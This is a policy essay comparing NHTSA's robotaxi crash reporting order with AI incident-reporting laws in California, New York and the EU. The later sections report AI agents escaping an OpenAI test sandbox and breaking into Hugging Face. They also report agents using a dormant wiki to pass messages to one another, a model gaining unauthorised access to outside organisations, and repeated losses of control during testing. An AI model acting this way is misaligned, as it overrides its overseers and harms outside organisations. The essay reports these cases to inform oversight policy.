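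Waymo counts crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA. It focuses on crashes with injuries or air bag deployments, which are easier to identify in both the Waymo and benchmark records, and so avoids the question of what a reasonable person would report. It publishes the report numbers, so anyone can check which crashes it counted. But Waymo also supplies the mileage and chooses the benchmark.

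The comparison depends heavily on the benchmark used for human drivers. Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that it says are never reported to police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes. With these adjustments, the human rate for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues got 1.27 using unadjusted police records for the wider urban area.

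The correction for unreported crashes can explain only a small part of that fivefold gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography. Waymo's choice is defensible, because a robotaxi working in central San Francisco should not be judged against crash rates in quiet suburbs across the bay. It also makes the company look better, showing 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with about 76% fewer using the IIHS rates. Waymo has far fewer injury crashes in both comparisons, but they cover different periods, and the exact percentage is less certain than the direction.

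### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car, and started removing the monitors in January 2026. Of the 43 crashes that Motorhead counted, 19 happened with a monitor aboard and 24 without. At least two of the crashes sent someone to hospital.

The commercial version of Tesla's newest vehicle, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals. It entered service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). By mid-November, Tesla had reported eight Cybercab crashes (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and four involved supervised versions fitted with controls. The crashes ranged from hitting a pothole at 5 mph to a collision with a passenger car at 53 mph.

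Tesla's robotaxi crash narratives have been public since May 2026, unlike those in its Level 2 reports. They helped the company because, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), most of the early crashes involved another driver hitting a Tesla from behind or along the side.

TechSpot reported that Tesla robotaxis had nine crashes over roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles, and compared this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. As in the top row of the table, the two rates count different kinds of crashes. In one of the nine, a Tesla hit a metal chain across a car park entrance at 6 mph, which few people would report to the police. The human figure is also a national average. In the IIHS study, which left out freeways, human drivers had a police-reported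 crash about every 246,000 miles.

A fairer comparison would use raw counts for both companies. Tesla's 24 driverless crashes over nearly 2 million miles come to about 12 per million, against 7.4 for Waymo in the IIHS sample. Tesla also reported under the narrower 2025 rules, which leave out many small bumps that Waymo had to include, so the real gap may be wider. But with only 24 crashes, Tesla's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 18 per million miles. The two companies also drove in different places and years, and Motorhead does not show where the mileage figure comes from. Tesla's driverless cars may well crash more often than Waymo's did, but the available data are not enough to determine by how much, or whether Tesla's cars crash more often than human drivers do.

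Five of Tesla's crashes happened while a remote employee was driving. In July 2025, one employee drove a stuck car over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another hit a construction barricade. In May, a third steered a car into a hidden tree stump at 2 mph while helping it out of a dead-end street in Houston. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, reported two more in October.

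These crashes are hard to find in the data. Tesla marked the system as engaged in all five, and in two of them it did not record a remote operator in the field for driver type, so the operator appears only in the narrative. Even when a remote operator is recorded, the field does not show whether that employee was steering the car or only advising it. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its staff only advise. It has a tool for moving a stuck car forward at 2 mph, but said it had never used the tool outside training.

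### What Cruise left out

The order depends on companies describing their crashes honestly, and the best-known failure to do so involved Cruise. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The dragging was the most useful fact in the case because it revealed a defect in how the car responded after a collision. Many human drivers might also have hit a person thrown in front of them, but a driver who had just done so would be unlikely to move the car without checking where the person was. A form that recorded only a struck pedestrian and a serious injury would have been accurate, but NHTSA could not have learned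 of the defect from it.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company took its driverless cars off the road. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty and to accept closer supervision of its reporting. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that deferred prosecution. Losing its state permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines, which were small for a subsidiary of General Motors.

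### Trouble without a crash

Even a company that follows the order fully reports only crashes, and a robotaxi can do harm without hitting anything. In 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department complained of dozens of cases in which driverless cars had got in the way of its crews, for instance by stopping in front of a fire engine. The order does not require a report when a robotaxi delays an ambulance but does not collide with anything. Teoh and colleagues therefore could not have found such cases in NHTSA's data, and a lower crash rate does not rule them out.

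The data covers only crashes, so it leaves out near misses and trips without incident. Lambert wrote that every remote takeover in Tesla's data had ended in a collision, but a takeover that didn't end in one would not be in the data. Tesla does not say how many remote takeovers there have been. Five crashes in 50 takeovers would be alarming, but five in 50,000 probably would not be.

### Why NHTSA won't ask for mileage

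Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require monthly mileage from every ADS company, broken down by location and by whether a human was supervising. They also want the form to record who or what was driving at the moment of impact. The form would use the same injury scale and crash categories as other federal databases, since "minor damage" is loosely defined at present. NHTSA could also mark one record per crash as the main one and forbid companies to redact entire narratives.

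With those changes, a researcher could download the file and calculate a rate the same day. Reading every narrative by hand won't work for much longer as the fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey similarly warned in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

Commenters on the order's renewal had already proposed several of these ideas to NHTSA, which rejected most of them in May 2026. The agency wrote that the order is not designed to support "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and that collecting total mileage would change the order's focus and add to the burden on companies. It can still demand mileage during an investigation, as it has from Tesla. NHTSA also rejected collecting reports of near misses because of the burden, but it promised to consider ways to present the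 data that would help the public.

The Avride case supports NHTSA's position because the problem was visible without a crash rate. The agency opened an investigation in May 2026 after seeing a pattern in the 16 crashes: cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic and hit objects sticking out into the lane. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles to correct software that could change lanes without yielding.

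But that works only for faults that are obvious in a single report. A robotaxi that brakes slightly too hard would have a series of ordinary rear-end crashes that each appeared to be the other driver's fault, and only its crash rate would reveal the problem. Avride also defended itself by saying that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage, but outsiders cannot check that claim from the order's data.

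The objection that reporting mileage would be a burden is weak for robotaxis, because a company that runs its own fleet already knows how far each car has driven. Waymo publishes its totals by city. The burden would be greater for makers of Level 2 systems, many of which receive little data from their customers' cars. NHTSA could ask only ADS operators for mileage, just as it already asks only them to report minor crashes.

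### The planned rule and the bills in Congress

NHTSA may have to answer these requests again if it goes ahead with its planned regulation (RIN 2127-AM63 in the federal rulemaking agenda). In May 2026 the agency said that "if a proposed rule is published", the public could comment on the order's nature and scope, which would reopen the question of mileage. It also invited research on whether 30 seconds is the right window for counting a system as engaged.

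Congress could decide the matter first. Bills introduced in 2026 would replace the order or write it into law, and the proposals include quarterly mileage reports. A law with that requirement would oblige NHTSA to collect mileage figures whether or not the agency wanted to compare crash rates. Any bill not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

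## The order as a model for reporting AI incidents

Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted incident reporting rules for AI systems other than robotaxis. NHTSA's order has been in effect longer than any of those rules.

Most proposals for AI incident reporting use models other than the order. In *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, Shaffer Shane urged the UK to learn from aviation and medicine. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) drew on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, including pharmaceuticals, railways and dams. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) called for mandatory reports on deployed AI systems that might threaten national security.

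Other proposals differ on whether to require companies to report incidents. Robusto (2025), in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress for a voluntary national hub. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes combining mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and reports from citizens.

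No prominent proposal uses NHTSA's order as its main template, so the part-by-part comparison below is original.

### The order beside the AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines by the amount of computing used to train them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident" (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

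The EU's AI Act contains two incident-reporting duties. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, and Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

| | NHTSA's order | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Article 55 | EU Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | 106 named companies | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of systemic-risk models | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
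| **Trigger** | A crash that meets set criteria | Critical safety incident | Same as SB 53 | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| **What starts the deadline** | Any information, verified or not | Discovery of the incident | Determining that an incident occurred | Learning that the model was involved | Finding a likely causal link, with an outer limit that runs from awareness |
| **Deadline** | 5 days, or monthly | 15 days, sooner if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets days | 15 days, less for the gravest cases |
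| **Who sees the report** | NHTSA and, by default, the public | State officials and those they share it with | State officials | EU AI Office and national authorities | National authorities |
| **Maximum penalty** | $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Same as Article 55 |

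Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* also gives the 72-hour figure for New York and suggests that Brussels may come under pressure to match it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, companies may sign the EU code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55, and the code allows five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

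The triggers differ more than the deadlines. Anyone at the scene of a crash can see whether an air bag went off. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

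The EU's definition also requires judgment. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that many of these terms are vague or undefined. In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* observed that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

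### What carries over

Few companies train the largest models, so a regulator could list them by name, as NHTSA does, so that there is no doubt about who must report. The list should include companies that run AI agents on someone else's model, just as NHTSA's includes fleet operators and suppliers. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers but not deployers, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes.

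The order also covers prototypes. Similar coverage would matter a great deal for AI, because developers usually use their most capable models internally before releasing them.

The order's definition of notice is probably the part most worth copying, because an allegation is enough to count as notice. By contrast, a developer that is still working out whether its model "deceived" anyone can argue that it hasn't yet discovered a critical safety incident, so its 15 days to report haven't begun. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials need reports to find out whether an incident involved deception or increased risk, so it makes little sense for the state laws to require that answer first.

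Accepting unverified allegations as notice works for cars partly because only certain crashes must be reported. A complaint to Ford matters under the order only if it alleges a crash with a consequence such as an injury or an air bag deployment. General-purpose AI has billions of users, and a developer that had to report every allegation of harm would overwhelm the regulator with complaints about bad advice. An AI version would need a short list of events that a company can recognise without an investigation.

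The order sets shorter reporting deadlines for more serious crashes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which laid out the approach behind SB 53, similarly recommended asking for more documentation as incidents get more serious. An AI regulator could ask for a report within five days when an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, and a monthly report when an agent gets out of its test environment but affects nobody else.

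**A standard form.** SB 53 requires little beyond the date, the nature of the incident and whether it was associated with a frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The European Commission's template is more detailed, with fields including the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and the provider's response, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

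*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) offers a template with separate fields for the model version, its level of autonomy, the outside tools it could use and the safeguards in place. Separate fields make it harder to leave something out by writing a vague summary. Given Cruise's omission, it would be sensible to add a question about what the system did after the first harm.

None of the AI laws in the table makes incident reports **public by default**. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records act, although state officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. From January 2027, the state must publish an aggregated, anonymised summary each year, but a researcher could not use it to do what Teoh and colleagues did with Waymo's crashes.

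A regulator collecting AI incident reports would have good reason not to copy NHTSA exactly. An account of how an agent broke into a computer system might help someone do it again, whereas a crash narrative doesn't help anyone cause another crash. The regulator could publish the basic fields immediately and release the technical narrative once the affected companies have fixed the flaw.

### What depends on cars

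A crash is a physical event with a place and a time, but many AI incidents are not. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts. That could be counted as one incident or thousands, and it has no obvious equivalent to a crash's moment of impact. The Next Web pointed out that the EU code sets no clear deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways without causing measurable harm.

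Police records give NHTSA a partial check on what carmakers file, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the wiki takeover. News coverage can help (Shaffer Shane counts more than 10,000 AI safety incidents recorded by news outlets since 2014), but journalists can't see inside a company's test environment. The victim of an incident may be the best independent source. California's SB 53 lets victims report by requiring a way for members of the public to report incidents too.

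NHTSA can also investigate reported crashes and press for a recall, as it did with Autopilot and Avride. In California, AI incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response and has no power to recall a model.

The EU comes closer, since its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines since August 2026, though The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had 36 people. For high-risk systems, the law firm Latham & Watkins says the available measures include withdrawals and restrictions on distribution.

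NHTSA issued its order under an existing vehicle safety law. The United States has no general AI safety statute that would support a similar order for AI incidents, so Congress would probably have to pass one first.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in public products and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. AI agents running on the models escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and said an autonomous agent had carried it out. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

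California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Because nobody was hurt, only the law's deception category could have applied. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI and that the test was arguably not designed to provoke this behaviour, but they doubted that the break-in showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

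Whether European law requires such incidents to be reported is disputed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One difficulty is that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about models that escape testing.

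OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, but the office found the company's voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent it a request for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office also sent a request to Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

NHTSA's order covers only vehicles, so an equivalent for AI would need its own trigger for reporting. Suppose a company had to report whenever an AI system under its control entered someone else's computers without permission. The break-in would qualify, and nobody would have to decide whether it involved deception or catastrophe. It would qualify even though one model was unreleased, because the order covers a prototype that crashes on a public road, though not one that crashes on a private test track. Agents that leave a sandbox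 and enter another company's systems are like the prototype on the public road.

If OpenAI first learned of a possible link between the attack and its agents on 16 July, a five-day report would have been due on 21 July, the day it publicly disclosed the link. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 19 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 31 July. Hugging Face's announcement would not have counted as notice to OpenAI unless something connected the attack to OpenAI's agents. But OpenAI's own logs would have counted, and the reporting periods might therefore have started earlier.

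The more important dates may come before the attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes an allegation that the company ignored obvious signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped the sandbox. If the allegation is true, a rule that copied the order's focus on crashes would not have covered the escape, because an escape that harms nobody is a near miss. A monthly report on escapes might have revealed it, but could also have arrived after the attack.

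Under a similar order, the public would probably have learned less at first than OpenAI volunteered. A form filed within five days would have given the date, the models, the organisation affected and a short narrative, and NHTSA publishes its files only once a month. Arnold and Llerena list questions that were still open after OpenAI's announcement, including how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, how long the company took to detect the breach and whether anything similar had happened before. A good form could include all of these questions, but an investigator would need access to the logs to check the answers.

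OpenAI says it has since published a detailed technical report and an independent one. Mandatory publication would be more useful for incidents that never made the news. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

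Even a full list of those 80 incidents would not show how many tests OpenAI had run, just as the robotaxi data do not show how many miles the cars drove. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends estimating exposure and harm separately. A developer can count the tests it runs on its own computers, so an AI regulator would have little excuse for repeating NHTSA's decision not to collect mileage.

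### Confidential reporting, as in aviation

Some safety specialists would instead model AI incident reporting on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which pilots, controllers and other workers report near misses and safety breaches in confidence. They send the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish the workers, rather than to the aviation regulator. Workers who report usually get limited immunity from penalties, and NASA shares the lessons with the industry. Supporters credit the system with a sharp fall in deaths after it began, though its effect is hard to separate from that of other safety improvements.

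The argument for doing the same with AI is that near misses often leave no trace outside the company. If every report brings headlines and a lawsuit, companies have a reason not to look hard for incidents, much as carmakers with poor crash detection file fewer reports and look safer. OpenAI complained that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem it said every major AI lab had found. Arnold and Llerena, who favour mandatory reporting, would let companies anonymise and combine some reports. They would also set minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by testing less.

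Advocates of mandatory reports reply that voluntary disclosure lets the company with the most to lose decide what to disclose. Consumer Reports takes this view of vehicle crashes, and the wiki case supports it for AI. OpenAI confirmed the takeover on 5 September, but its leadership had known for weeks. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary scheme, along with six reports on model behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered the release. The six reports and the 80 in California's complaint may not count the same kind of event, but OpenAI decided which ones to make public.

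Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether incident reporting needs to be mandatory. About 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US database of problems with medicines and medical devices, come from companies that are required to file them. But the US aviation regulator's database of aircraft collisions with wildlife captures about 91% of incidents even though reporting is voluntary. Both figures come from Paper Notes' *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a summary of Wei and Heim's study. The wildlife result may not carry over to AI companies, because pilots have little reason to hide these collisions.

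Aviation uses both approaches. The immunity protects individual workers, not airlines, and it does not cover accidents or crimes. Airlines must still report accidents to federal investigators, who publish their findings. A reporting system for AI incidents could do the same, with mandatory public reports when an incident affects outsiders and a confidential channel for employees who see a near miss.

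SB 53 already protects whistleblowers from retaliation. It also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their own models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But it has no neutral body like NASA to collect reports of near misses and tell the rest of the industry what went wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, says California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

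A federal system could take over some AI incident reporting without a new California law. SB 53 lets a developer meet its incident reporting duty by following other rules that the state has designated, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. If those rules required reports to be published, Californians would see more than they do now. If they kept reports secret, a developer could satisfy both governments without the incident ever becoming public.
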